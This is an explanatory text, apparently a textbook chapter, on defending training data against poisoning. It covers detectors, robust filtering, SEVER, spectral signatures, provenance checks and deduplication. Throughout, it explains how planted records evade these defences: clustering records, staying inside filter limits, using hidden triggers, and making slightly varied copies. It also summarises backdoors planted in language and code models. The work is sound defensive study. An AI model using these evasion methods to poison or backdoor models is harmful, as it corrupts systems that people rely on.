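The test can also flag honest records. A genuine but rare case may make the model fit common cases less well and lower its accuracy on a test set with few cases like it. A large drop in accuracy is a good reason to inspect a record, but it is weak evidence of who caused the error, and a small drop doesn't show that the record is safe.

Influence functions are more useful after the classifier has made a known mistake. If it misreads a stop sign on the road, the analyst can use that sign as t and rank the training records by their effect on the prediction. NIST describes a technique with the same aim, poison forensics, which traces an attack detected after deployment back to its source in the training set. Attackers can also use influence functions to create planted records, and NIST cites work by Koh and Liang that shows how.

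### Patterns across records

Planted records often do their damage together, so it makes sense to test them in groups. Testing every possible group is infeasible, because there are about 2 × 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 records from 1,000, so the analyst needs some reason to group records, such as a shared source, time, wording or label.

A shared source is usually the most useful clue. The mean of 30 genuine delivery times has a standard error of 10/√30, or 1.8 minutes. If Northside planted 30 delivery times of 79 minutes, its mean would be 29 minutes too high, about 16 standard errors, although each record passes the script. Mixing in 70 genuine times wouldn't hide them. Northside's mean would be 58.7 minutes, still almost nine standard errors too high, because the standard error for 100 records is 1 minute.

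An adversary who controls many sources can avoid detection by this test. If 30 contractors each have 33 records, one of them a planted 79 minutes, each contractor's mean rises by about 0.9 minutes, only half a standard error. The threat statement should therefore include an estimate of how many sources one adversary could control. The number is small for courier contractors, who need vans, but may be in the thousands for free online accounts.

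For a trained model, the equivalent test is to remove one source, retrain and compare the two models. Testing 20 suppliers this way takes 20 extra training runs, however many records they supplied. Comparing accuracy for each class and for groups such as the self-employed helps because a large error in a small group hardly changes overall accuracy. NIST calls attacks on such groups subpopulation poisoning. These attacks need only a small number of planted records, proportional to the size of the group, and NIST cites an impossibility result for defending against them.

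The analyst can also run both models on a large pool of unlabeled inputs and read the cases where they disagree. This can reveal a targeted attack that the labeled test set misses, but only if the pool contains inputs similar to the target. Clarke and colleagues found that a backdoor can look weak until other data is present, so removing a source from the full dataset is safer than training on that source alone.

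Timing is another clue. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the NSA, CISA and others, advises operators to watch how quickly a system's performance changes. Slow changes are more likely to come from data drift, where incoming data has gradually moved away from the training data, and abrupt ones from an attack. This is a rough guide at best. A switch from miles to kilometres, which the same document lists as a cause of drift, can happen overnight, and a patient attacker can plant a few records a week.

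Timing is better evidence of planting when the attacker has a deadline. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its pages twice a month at known times, so an attacker can insert false text just before a snapshot and leave editors no time to remove it. The guidance cites an analysis in which attackers could poison as much as 6.5 percent of Wikipedia this way. It recommends capturing the pages in random order, or freezing edits long enough for review before releasing a snapshot.

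Planted documents may also share wording. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted all contained the same trigger phrase, so an analyst could look for phrases that are common in one batch and rare elsewhere. The search would also find licence notices and page templates, which someone would have to sort through. This is hard work in a very large dataset. Anand (2026) points out in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* that a few hundred files can easily escape detection in such extensive and varied data.

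Most shared patterns show only that the records have a common cause, which may be innocent. Occasionally a pattern also suggests that someone chose the values deliberately. If a faulty clock had added 29 minutes to Northside's times, they would vary around 79, and nearly half would exceed 80. Instead, all thirty fall just below 80, which suggests that somebody knew the limit. But a driver whose real time was 95 minutes may have typed 79 just to get a rejected record accepted.

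### Tools that look for wrong labels

Some cleaning tools search for labels that don't fit the rest of the record. Confident learning, a method that Curtis Northcutt and colleagues developed, is a well-known example. The tool splits the data into parts, trains a model on all but one part, and predicts the labels in the part left out. It repeats this until every record has a prediction from a model that never saw it. For each class j it then calculates a threshold:

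tⱼ = average predicted probability of class j among records labeled j.

The tool flags a record if the model gives a class other than the recorded one a probability at or above that class's threshold. Suppose the lender's thresholds are 0.7 for "default" and 0.9 for "repaid". If a record is labeled "default" but the model gives "repaid" a probability of 0.93, the tool flags it.

Such a tool should catch planted labels that are scattered through the data, since these look just like honest mistakes. But confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, and an adversary can break this assumption by mislabeling only one kind of record. If the self-employed records contain 120 planted defaults and 100 genuine repayments, the model gives "default" a probability of about 0.55 and "repaid" about 0.45. Neither reaches its threshold, so the tool flags none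 of these records. If the adversary plants 300 defaults instead, the probability of default rises to 0.75, and the tool flags the 100 genuine records as errors.

Backdoors cause a similar problem. If 500 images carry a white patch and the false label 7, each part of the data contains some of them. A model trained on the other parts may have learned that the patch means 7, and its prediction will then agree with the false label. The tool therefore works best on planted labels too few or too scattered to teach the model anything. It can't find clean-label poisoning.

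NIST lists a label-cleaning method that Paudice and colleagues designed specifically for attacks that flip labels. It also reports that two other sanitization methods failed against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers.

### Provenance and trusted copies

Comparing a dataset with a trusted copy can settle questions that examining the dataset alone can't. If Sally's original form gives her age as 30 and the change log shows that a clerk entered 300, the age is almost certainly a typo. If there is no form, the whole record becomes doubtful. A comparison can also reveal missing records, which a detector can't score. Anand counts erasing part of a dataset as a form of manipulation.

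The usual check for downloaded data is a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. NSA advises curators to publish a hash for every item and users to discard any item that doesn't match. NIST recommends the same check against attackers who buy expired domains. For data that an organisation holds itself, NSA recommends an append-only record of changes, in which each revision is a new entry signed by the person who made it. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the organisation should stop the training and audit the database.

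A failed hash check shows that an item has changed, but the website's owner may only have resized a photo. A match shows that the item is the one the curator saw, but it may already have been poisoned by then. Similarly, NSA notes that content credentials, the signed metadata that records a file's origin and edits, don't show whether the content is true.

Data crawled from the open web has no curator and no original version to compare with. The NSA suggests relying on agreement, for example by trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites. Poison Fountain asks many site owners to serve poisoned data, so agreement is good evidence only if the sites are independent. The rule also throws out honest material that appears in only one place. The NSA advises organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly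 not to use it until there are better ways to establish trust.

### Repair, delete, quarantine or ask

Each way of treating a suspicious record has a different cost if the analyst has misjudged it.

| Action | If the record was planted | If the error was honest |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Hides the sign of tampering and keeps the rest of the record, including its label | Keeps the information, provided the correction is right |
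| Delete | Removes this record, but others from the same source may remain | Loses information, which matters most for rare cases |
| Quarantine | Keeps the record out of training and available as evidence | Delays its use and takes a reviewer's time |
| Ask the source | May warn the adversary, who can also lie | Often gives the best correction, but takes time |

For the choice between keeping a record and deleting it, a simple calculation helps. Let q be the probability that somebody planted the record, K the cost of keeping a planted record and D the cost of deleting an honest one. Deleting is better on average when qK is greater than (1 − q)D, or

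q > D / (K + D).

If keeping a planted record would do 99 times as much harm as deleting an honest one, the analyst should delete any record with more than a 1 percent chance of being planted. The threat statement gives a rough estimate of that chance. In a staff table that only two trusted clerks can edit, it is tiny, and repairing obvious typos is sensible. On a form open to the public, it may be much higher. The two harms also vary. Deleting one of three high-income examples does far more harm than deleting one of 3,000, and keeping a planted record does more harm if 29 others were planted for the same attack. Where the evidence points to a group, the analyst should therefore make one decision for the whole source.

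NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against" and recommends combining access controls, sanitization and provenance checks. NSA tells curators to remove changed items or flag them for review. It also says that suspicious data "should not be stored", which, taken literally, would rule out quarantine. Storing it where no training program can read it seems wiser, because seven odd records from one supplier in March may mean little until 20 more arrive in June. Poison forensics also requires the old records.

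Souly and colleagues found that 250 planted documents worked in models trained on very different amounts of clean text. This seems to weaken another piece of the NSA's earlier advice, which was to add clean data so that the model "forgets" the poison, provided the planted examples are few.

In Northside's case, the courier company should quarantine all 30 records and check them against a source other than Northside, such as the customers' delivery receipts, which show the time. If the receipts confirm the long times, the records are genuine and belong in the data. If the receipts show ordinary times and the handset clocks are off by half an hour, the company can correct the records and keep them. If the receipts show ordinary times and the clocks are right, the company should delete the records and check everything else that Northside has sent.

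## Removing anomalies when planted records are made to look normal

The courier company could check Northside's 30 records against delivery receipts. Checking each of 25,000 film reviews would take too long, so most defenders rely on detectors for large datasets. Detectors work well against careless attackers, but the damage an adaptive attacker can still do depends heavily on the data.

### Five detectors

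Koh and colleagues set out the general procedure. The defender:

1. fits the detector to the whole dataset, including any planted records
2. gives every record a score
3. sets a threshold for each class, for example so that 5 percent of its records exceed it, and removes those records
4. trains the model on what remains.

They tested five detectors, mainly on two-class classifiers. In the table below, x is a record's list of numbers (for an email, how often each word occurs) and y is its label. The class centre, μ_y, is the average of all records with label y, and μ₊ and μ₋ are the centres of the two classes.

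| Detector | Score | Records it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Class centre | ‖x − μ_y‖ | Those far from the centre of their class |
| Slab | absolute value of (μ₊ − μ₋)ᵀ(x − μ_y) | Those far from their centre along the line between the two centres |
| Training loss | ℓ(θ; x, y) | Those that a model trained on the full dataset fits badly |
| Subspace | ‖x − BBᵀx‖ | Those that don't follow the main patterns in the data |
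| Nearest neighbours | distance from x to its fifth nearest record | Those with few others nearby |

The training-loss score uses the penalty the model minimises in training. Koh and colleagues mostly trained linear support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes with a flat boundary. An SVM's penalty is max(0, 1 − yθᵀx), where y is 1 or −1 and θ holds the model's weights. It is zero for a record well on the correct side of the boundary and grows as the record moves toward the wrong side. In the subspace score, the columns of B are the few directions that together reproduce about 95 percent of the data.

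The class-centre and slab detectors can rank the same records differently. Suppose the lender describes applicants with two numbers, and the centre is (4, 0) for those who repaid and (0, 0) for those who defaulted. Two records labeled "repaid", at (4, 3) and (1, 0), both lie 3 units from their class centre, so the class-centre detector gives them the same score. Their slab scores are 0 and 12, because only the record at (1, 0) is shifted from its class centre towards the defaulters' centre. The training-loss detector works much like the slab detector, except that it learns from the data which direction matters.

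### How planted records pass

A few planted records can change the nearest-neighbour detector's scores. A single planted record 10 units from everything else has a score of 10. Six planted records at the same spot each have a score of 0, because each has five others right next to it. Accidental typos rarely form such a cluster.

Grouping planted records also helps them evade the subspace and training-loss detectors. If many of them share a location, the fitted subspace may tilt to include them. The model is also more likely to fit them, since fitting one fits them all, and their loss is low once it does.

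The class-centre and slab detectors are much more stable. If 3 percent of a class is planted and each planted record lies within a distance r of the centre, together they move the centre by at most about 0.03r. But the detector then accepts every record within a nearly fixed region, like the courier's limits of 20 and 80 minutes, and an attacker can search that region for the most harmful place to put planted records.

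With many features, that region is large. Suppose a record has 400 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. Genuine records then typically lie √400, or 20, units from the centre, because small deviations in 400 features add up. The detector has to accept records at about that distance, so an attacker can place a record about 20 units from the centre in the most harmful direction.

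Koh and colleagues built attacks that exploit both weaknesses by placing planted records close together inside the permitted region. They also proved that grouping the records need not weaken an attack on a two-class SVM or logistic regression (another common linear classifier). An attacker who can produce a given model with some number of planted records can produce the same model with that number or fewer, placed at only two points, one for each class.

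The reason is easiest to see for an SVM. Each planted record that incurs a penalty shifts the weights in proportion to its features, so 20 different such records with the same label have the same combined effect as 20 copies of their average. If the permitted region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it also contains that average.

The theorem assumes that the region is convex for each class and stays fixed when the attacker regroups the records. It also allows fractional copies, such as 12.5 records at one point. In practice the region shifts a little because the defender fits the detector to the planted data, but Koh and colleagues expect this shift to usually favour the attacker. Attacking an SVM with more classes takes more points, up to 90 for ten classes. Removing repeated records would catch exact copies, but an attacker can make the copies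 slightly different.

### What the attacks achieved

Koh and colleagues gave the attacker strong advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data, the test data and the training method. The attacker could add planted records equal to 3 percent of the clean ones, and the defender removed 5 percent of each class. Koh and colleagues ran each detector separately and judged each attack by how well it did against the detector that limited it most.

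| Dataset | Training records | Features | Error on clean data | Error with 3 percent planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | Hardly changed |
| Dogfish (photos of dogs and fish) | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron (spam) | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 24% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29% |

The digits 1 and 7 form two well-separated classes, so planted records that stay within the region the filter permits can do little harm. Film reviews contain tens of thousands of words that are unrelated to whether the reviewer liked the film. These words enlarge the permitted region without moving the classes further apart, which leaves more room for harmful records.

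The attacks can take little compute. One took 27 seconds on two processor cores to find planted emails that raised the error on the Enron data to 17 percent.

The class-centre detector was essential, because without a limit on distance an attacker can change the model arbitrarily. The slab detector lowered the error that attackers achieved by a few percentage points, and the training-loss detector did the same on Enron. The nearest-neighbour and subspace detectors added almost nothing. The training-loss detector became much more useful when the defender used a different loss function than the attacker expected, or unexpectedly made only a single pass over the data. It then reduced the damage considerably, while the attacks still worked against the other detectors. The attacker could respond by leaving a wider safety margin.

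None of the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tested got past the detectors, because their designers had considered only the learning algorithm and not the filtering before it. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) reports the same for a spam filter trained on 200 emails. Forty planted emails raised the filter's error from 11.2 to 19.5 percent, but the error was 11.4 percent when the defender first ran a nearest-neighbour detector.

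This detector benefited from trusted data as well as from a careless attacker. Paudice and colleagues fitted it to 200 trusted emails and measured each new email's distance only to those, so planted emails could not make one another look normal.

They found that attacks that only flip labels are harder to detect, because the rest of each record is genuine. Koh and colleagues also tried label flips and found them much weaker than their own attacks. Label flips therefore seem more dangerous than attacks designed without a detector in mind, but less dangerous than attacks designed to evade one.

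### A limit on the damage

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculate an approximate upper limit on the damage from any attack, known or unknown. The limit applies when the defender removes every record outside a permitted region and then trains a linear classifier such as an SVM.

Let p be the number of planted records divided by the number of clean ones. For any model θ,

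worst-case loss ≤ (average loss of θ on clean data) + p × (largest loss of θ on any permitted record).

Training picks the model with the lowest total loss on clean and planted records together, so its total can't be higher than θ's. The planted records can add at most p times the largest permitted loss to θ's total. Since losses are never negative, the trained model's loss on the clean records alone can't exceed θ's total either. The defender can choose any θ, so the algorithm searches for the one that gives the lowest limit on that clean-record loss.

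For example, suppose a model has an average loss of 0.03 on clean data and a loss of at most 0.2 on every permitted record. If the attacker adds records equal to 30 percent of the clean data, the worst-case loss is 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.09. An SVM's loss is at least 1 for each record it misclassifies, so it would misclassify at most 9 percent of the clean records.

The certificate assumes that the dataset is large enough for the loss on new data to be close to the loss on clean training data, and that the detector does not remove clean records that matter much to the model. Paudice and colleagues also point out that the certificate limits the loss rather than the error rate, so it may be quite loose.

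Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the defender the true class centres, which no real defender knows. On the two image datasets, even with 30 percent planted records, the certificate bounded the error at 7 percent for the digits and 10 percent for Dogfish, and no attack they tried raised it above 4 percent. On IMDB, however, 3 percent planted reviews raised the error from 12 to 23 percent, even with the true centres.

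They then fitted the detector to the poisoned data, as a real defender might have to. When up to 5 percent of the records were planted, the certificate still protected both image datasets. At 30 percent, the planted records moved the class centres, which rotated the line between them. The slab rotated with the line and let in records far outside the original region. The error rose to 40 percent on the digits and 22 percent on Dogfish.

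The calculation needs clean data, so the certificate can't cover a dataset that may already contain planted records. A defender can use it at the design stage, on a clean dataset similar to the real one, to find out whether planted records that pass a proposed detector could do too much damage.

### Filtering along the direction of largest variance

Robust filtering looks for the combined effect of planted records. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, observe that a defender doesn't have to find every planted record. If planted records lie 20 units from the centre in random directions, they may be impossible to tell from genuine ones, but their effects on the mean largely cancel. The dangerous ones all shift the mean in roughly the same direction, which increases the variance in that direction.

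To estimate a mean, the method works as follows:

1. Calculate the mean of the records and find the direction in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is about what genuine data should have, stop and use the mean.
3. Otherwise, score each record by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
4. Remove records with the highest scores and return to step 1.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records with 400 independent features, each with a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Most genuine records then lie about 20 units from the centre. An attacker replaces 300 of the records, or 3 percent, with records exactly 20 units from the centre, all in the same direction. The class-centre detector can't remove the planted records without also removing much of the genuine data. Together, the planted records move the mean by 0.03 × 20, or 0.6.

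In the attacker's direction, though, genuine records vary by only about 1 unit. The planted ones add roughly 0.03 × 20² = 12 to the variance, raising it from 1 to about 13. Chance alone would raise the largest variance in such a sample to only about 1.4. Each planted record scores (20 − 0.6)², or about 376, measured from the shifted mean, while the average genuine record scores below 2. The filter can remove all 300 planted records while removing few or no genuine ones.

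An attacker who knows about the filter has to place the records closer in. In general, if a share p of planted records moves the mean by δ, they must lie δ/p away on average in that direction, which adds about

p × (δ/p)² = δ²/p

to the variance. Suppose the filter tolerates an excess variance of 1. Three percent of planted records can then move the mean by at most about √0.03, or 0.17, without being removed.

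This formula doesn't depend on the number of features. With 40,000 features, genuine records lie about 200 units from the centre, so planted records at that distance would move an unfiltered mean by 6, while the filter's limit would still be 0.17.

The number of records needed grows with the number of features. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) gives a guarantee that requires on the order of d/p² records, ignoring constants and logarithms, where d is the number of features and p is the fraction of records that are planted. For 400 features and 3 percent planted, d/p² is about 440,000, although an attack as crude as the one above would show up with far fewer records. The paper's algorithms scale to hundreds of features.

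The filter also requires the analyst to know roughly how much genuine data should vary in every direction. Excess variance is obvious if every direction should have a variance of 1, as in the example, but genuine incomes in real tables may vary enormously. Some error also remains with any method. Even for normally distributed data, no estimator can guarantee an error smaller than a constant times p, and if the variance is only assumed to be bounded, the limit grows with √p.

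### SEVER

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) extends the filter from means to trained models. The defender trains the model as usual, computes each record's gradient (its pull on the model's parameters), and finds the direction in which the gradients vary most. The defender then removes the records furthest along that direction and trains again. A planted record affects the model only if it pulls on the parameters, and when a group of planted records pulls the same way, the gradients vary more in that direction.

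The guarantee requires that the gradients of genuine records have limited variance in every direction. The remaining error then grows with the square root of the share of planted records and does not depend on the number of features.

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER on the Enron emails in 96 settings, using attacks developed by Koh and colleagues. When 1 percent of the records were planted, SEVER's error was at most 7.3 percent. The worst errors of the other methods, which included removing records by distance, loss or gradient size, ranged from 13.4 to 20.5 percent. When 3 percent were planted, SEVER's error was at most 7 percent against 42 of 48 attacks but reached 13.5 percent against the most damaging one.

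In the six harder cases, the poisoned model classified some of the planted emails correctly, so their gradients were zero and SEVER could not detect them. After SEVER removed other planted emails and retrained the model, the model misclassified some of the undetected ones, and SEVER could then detect them. Two rounds of removal were too few for these attacks. With three, the error was at most 7.4 percent in all six.

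On two regression tasks, most of the simpler detectors did worse than no detector once the attack was strong enough. They removed mainly genuine records, so planted records made up a larger share of the remaining data.

These results are encouraging, but the test conditions favoured the defender in two ways. The researchers based the number of records to remove on the true planted share, which a real defender would have to guess. On Enron, they used the worst setting of an attack built to evade other detectors. An attack designed from the start to keep SEVER's scores low would be a harder test. SEVER's guarantee limits what such an attack could achieve, but it gives little assurance on Enron because the dataset has fewer training records than features.

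Diakonikolas and colleagues also warn that real datasets often have a few directions with very large variance. A defender can't tell from the variance alone whether an attack or genuine differences between records caused it.

### Spectral signatures and activation clustering

Comparing the raw pixels of photos reveals little about what they show, so detectors for neural networks usually work on the network's representations. A representation is the list of numbers the network computes for an input in one of its last layers, just before it chooses a class. A network with a backdoor has learned to respond to the trigger, so its representation of an input may reveal whether the trigger is present.

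Tran, Li and Madry proposed a detector of this kind in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). The defender trains a network on the untrusted data and takes its representations of all records with one label. The defender then subtracts their average, finds the direction of largest variance, and scores each record by its squared distance along that direction. The defender removes the highest-scoring records, repeats the process for every label, and trains a new network on the remaining records. This is much like one round of robust filtering for each label.

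In experiments, the method removed many of the planted records, and often all of them. The retrained network's misclassification rate on inputs with the trigger was within 1 percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

The method assumes that the trigger shifts the representations by more than genuine records of the class already differ. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes planted images with no visible trigger for which this assumption fails. The researchers specified the poisoned class and let the detector flag 135 images, although only 100 were planted. It found none of the 100 for most of the class pairs they tried, and almost half in the best case.

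Activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), starts from a similar idea. A poisoned network may label a real 7 as a 7 because of its shape, and a 3 with a white patch as a 7 because of the patch. Because the reasons differ, the representations should fall into two clusters. The defender trains a network on the untrusted data, collects the representations for each label, and reduces their dimensions because clustering works poorly in high dimensions. The k-means algorithm, which assigns each record to the nearest of k averages, then splits each label's representations into two clusters.

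K-means produces two clusters whether or not the class contains planted records, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out. The defender therefore needs a way to judge whether the split is real. A common measure is the silhouette score, which for each record is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is its average distance to the other records in its own cluster and b its average distance to those in the other cluster. An average close to 1 means that the clusters are well separated, which the defender takes as a sign of poisoning.

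*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that this score often fails. Clean image sets and sets that included images with a trigger had overlapping scores, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than sets with the trigger. The study's triggers exploited weaknesses of normally trained networks, so no planted records had shaped the representations, which makes this a harder test than the method was designed for. But the false alarms on clean sets would be a problem for any defender, because a clean class can easily have two clusters, such as photos of dogs indoors and outdoors.

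Subtle triggers are a problem for clustering even when the backdoor is planted. The 2021 overview gives the example of a single-pixel trigger in CIFAR-10 images, where planted and genuine records don't separate well.

### Results since 2022

Newer work suggests that harmful records do not always have a high loss. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) studied targeted clean-label attacks on images. When a network was trained from scratch on data that included 500 planted images, about 8 percent of them were enough to make the attack succeed. Removing the images with the highest loss took out more clean images and still missed many of these effective planted images.

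During training, though, the gradients of the effective images became isolated, moving away from those of their own class and from one another. Yang and colleagues' defence, EPIC, repeatedly picks a set of central images for each class and assigns every other image to the central image with the most similar gradient. It then drops any central image with no others assigned to it. In their tests, this sharply reduced the success of several targeted attacks and lowered accuracy only slightly.

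This seems to conflict with Koh and colleagues, whose planted records passed because they were close together, but the attackers worked under different limits. An attacker who can alter a photo only slightly has to start from many different photos, which behave differently from one another during training. If attackers can write whole records, they can make them as similar as they like, and EPIC may then find no isolated records to drop.

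One study had found that spectral signatures detect simple backdoor triggers at high rates in small models that work on program code, but *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) noted that it was unclear whether this would hold for stealthier triggers. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), every attack tested succeeded 100 percent of the time on unfiltered data, even when 1 percent of the data was planted. The study also warns that developers may be misled into preferring the poisoned model.

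Another recent approach trains a detector on examples of poison. In *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) made planted images with three known attacks and converted them to representations with the pretrained model ImageBind. They then trained ordinary classifiers to tell the planted images from clean ones, and tested the classifiers on 176,200 images from three datasets. An SVM did best, including on datasets that differed from its training data.

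Planted records can't distort the representations, as they can with spectral signatures, because the pretrained model wasn't trained on the suspicious dataset. But the detector learns to recognize three particular attacks. Gupta and Passerone's design lets defenders add a detector for each new attack, but this helps only after someone has obtained examples of that attack.

### Choosing a detector and a threshold

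The choice depends on the type of data and on what the threat statement says an outsider can change.

| Data | Detector to try first | Harmful records that may still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Few columns, with a trusted sample | Class centre and slab, fitted to the trusted sample | Records just inside the limits |
| Many numeric columns or word counts, for a linear model | SEVER, with at least three rounds | Groups that raise the variance only slightly |
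| Images or code, for a neural network | Spectral signatures | Records with subtle or hidden triggers |
| Photos that outsiders can alter only slightly | EPIC | Planted photos whose gradients stay close together |

For the simpler detectors, a trusted sample probably helps more than a better score. It keeps planted records from shifting the class centres or serving as one another's neighbours. Without a trusted sample, the defender can at least measure distances from the median of each column, which a few extreme records hardly affect.

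Removing a fixed share of the data is the simplest way to set the threshold, but that share doesn't depend on how many records are planted. In a dataset of 1,000 genuine records and 30 planted ones, removing 5 percent takes out about 51 records. Even a perfect detector would remove 21 genuine records. If all the planted records pass, all 51 removed records are genuine, and the planted share rises from 2.9 to 3.1 percent.

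Paudice and colleagues instead set the threshold separately for each class, using the scores of trusted records. At the 99th percentile, the defender expects to lose 1 percent of genuine records, and there is no limit on how many planted records can be removed. The trusted sample must be large enough, because with only 100 records in a class, the 99th percentile depends on the one or two highest-scoring records.

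A stricter threshold can reduce error under attack by much more than it raises error on clean data. In their test with the digits 1 and 7, a nearest-neighbour detector set at the 90th percentile raised the error on clean data from 3.7 to 4.4 percent. When planted records equal to 20 percent of the training set were added, it cut the error from 39.1 to 7.9 percent. These attacks were again designed without a detector in mind, so the benefit against an adaptive attacker would be smaller.

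A detector can also remove every record from a minority group. Of the lender's 2,000 genuine records, 100 describe self-employed people, whose incomes may be irregular. If these records lie furthest from the class centres, a detector that removes 5 percent could delete all 100, leaving the model with no examples of a group that makes up one in 20 applicants.

Robust filtering has the same weakness. If self-employed applicants make up 5 percent of the data and differ from the rest by 6 standard deviations in one direction, they add about 1.7 to the variance in that direction. The filter in the earlier example tolerated an excess of only 1, so it would start to remove them. An attacker might exploit this. Koh and colleagues mention, but do not test, attacks that cause the defender to throw out especially useful genuine records.

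Separate thresholds for each class protect a rare class but not a rare group within a class. The lender should therefore count removals by employment type, region and any other group that matters. If a detector would remove 5 percent of all records but 60 percent of those from self-employed applicants, someone should read a sample before deleting any. Where a group has enough trusted records, the lender can fit a separate detector to it, which would compare self-employed applicants with one another. When a group has only a handful of records, no detector can establish what is normal for it, so checking where the records came from is a better test.

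## Merging duplicates when copies may be planted

Duplicate removal targets records that are too similar, whereas anomaly detectors flag records that are too different from the rest. It limits how many exact copies of a planted record stay in the data, but it misses copies with a few changes. An attacker may also be able to use it to get genuine records removed.

### The steps of entity resolution

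Suppose the lender takes over another lender's customer list and wants one record per person. After lining up the columns of the two lists, it works in four steps:

1. Blocking: sort the records into blocks, for example by postcode, and compare only records in the same block.
2. Pair comparison: score each pair by how well its fields agree.
3. Grouping: combine the matching pairs into entity groups.
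4. Merging: replace each entity group with one record, for example by taking the most common value in each column.

Two records in different blocks are never compared, so no later step can match them. As *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* points out, blocking on a field amounts to assuming that it contains no errors. Accidental typos occasionally break this assumption, but when records are blocked on postcode, an attacker who wants copies to survive can break it every time by changing one digit. A second pass that blocks on date of birth would catch those copies, unless the attacker changes that field too.

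For the pair comparison, Fellegi and Sunter's ratio becomes a weight. For a single field, agreement adds

log₂(m/u),

where m is the probability that the field agrees in a true match and u the probability that it agrees in a non-match. If a field agrees in 90 percent of true matches and 1 percent of non-matches, agreement adds log₂(90), or about 6.5. Disagreement adds log₂(0.10/0.99), or about −3.3. The lender adds up the weights of all the fields and compares the total with the thresholds for a link and a non-link.

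The right threshold depends on how rare true matches are. If one pair in 1,000 within a block is a true match, agreement on one such field raises the probability of a match to only 8 percent. Agreement on two raises it to 89 percent, and on three to 99.9 percent. These figures assume that the fields agree or disagree independently, which often isn't true. Married couples share an address and often a surname, so agreement on both is weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

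The approach can be very accurate when no records are planted. With an early form of this rule, Newcombe and colleagues found about 98.3 percent of the true matches in their 1959 project, and about 0.7 percent of their links were wrong.

But someone can deliberately copy Sally's name, date of birth and postcode into a new record. All three fields then agree, and the pair scores 19.5 even though the new record is not about Sally.

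### Finding near-copies of text

Documents have no columns to compare, so engineers usually compare their phrases. One can list every run of five consecutive words in each document and define the similarity of two documents as

s = phrases in both / distinct phrases in either.

Computing this for every pair would take too long in a large collection, so MinHash estimates it faster. A hash function gives each phrase an effectively random number, and MinHash keeps only the smallest number for each document. Each phrase in either document is equally likely to have the smallest number overall, and the two documents' numbers match only if that phrase is in both. The probability of a match is therefore s.

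Repeating this with 400 hash functions gives each document 400 values, which the engineer might split into 20 bands of 20. Two documents become candidates for removal if all 20 values agree in at least one band. This is a form of blocking in which each document belongs to 20 blocks at once. The probability of catching a pair is

1 − (1 − s²⁰)²⁰.

That is about 92.5 percent for a pair with similarity 0.9, but only 21 percent at 0.8 and under 2 percent at 0.7.

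Small edits can therefore hide a copy. A 200-word document has 196 five-word phrases, and changing one word in the middle alters five of them. The edited copy's similarity to the original is then 0.95, and the method almost always catches the pair. Changing five words, spaced well apart, lowers the similarity to 0.77 and the chance of catching the pair to 11 percent. If an attacker edits two copies this way in different places, their similarity to each other is 0.59, and the chance of catching that pair is below 0.1 percent.

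Shorter bands catch more edited copies. Splitting the same 400 values into 40 bands of 10 raises the chance of catching the copy with five changed words to 96 percent. But it also flags about 4 percent of pairs with a similarity of only 0.5, up from 0.002 percent. Many of those pairs may be honest documents that share a template or a long quotation, so they need a closer comparison before anyone deletes them.

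### What duplicate removal stops

Removing exact copies gives a repeated record the weight of a single one. If an adversary plants 120 copies of one self-employed defaulter, the lender keeps one of them alongside 100 genuine records. This works only if the columns contain enough detail to distinguish people. In a table with only gender, age and label, thousands of genuine records would be identical, and removing the repeats would discard information about how common each kind of applicant is.

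In *Poisoned-MRAG*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested removal of exact copies against two attacks. Both targeted a system that answers questions about images by first retrieving similar image-text pairs from a database. For each target question, they planted five pairs meant to produce a false answer. InfoSeek, one of the two databases, held 481,782 pairs. One attack used the questioner's own image in all five pairs. The other used slightly altered generated images, so no two were the same.

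The defender computed a hash of every image with SHA-256, a standard hash function, and removed pairs whose images had the same hash.

| Attack | Database | Success before removal | Success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical images | InfoSeek | 98% | 54% |
| Identical images | OVEN | 96% | 78% |
| Altered images | InfoSeek | 94% | 94% |
| Altered images | OVEN | 88% | 88% |

Removing duplicates left one copy of each repeated image, and that copy alone still produced the false answer more than half the time. These figures don't carry over directly to training, because the system looks up a planted pair when it answers and a single pair can determine the answer, while a model in training usually needs to see more planted examples. But a hash misses altered copies in training data just as it does in a database. *POISONCRAFT* (2025) describes this kind of exact matching as common practice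 in retrieval systems.

Koh and colleagues remark that a little random noise is enough to get copies in training data past duplicate removal. In their attacks on text, they randomly rounded word counts up or down, which spread the planted records out, and then repeated each record two or three times to keep them concentrated. Removing exact copies would have eliminated half to two-thirds of those records, but an attacker who expected this could have varied the repeats.

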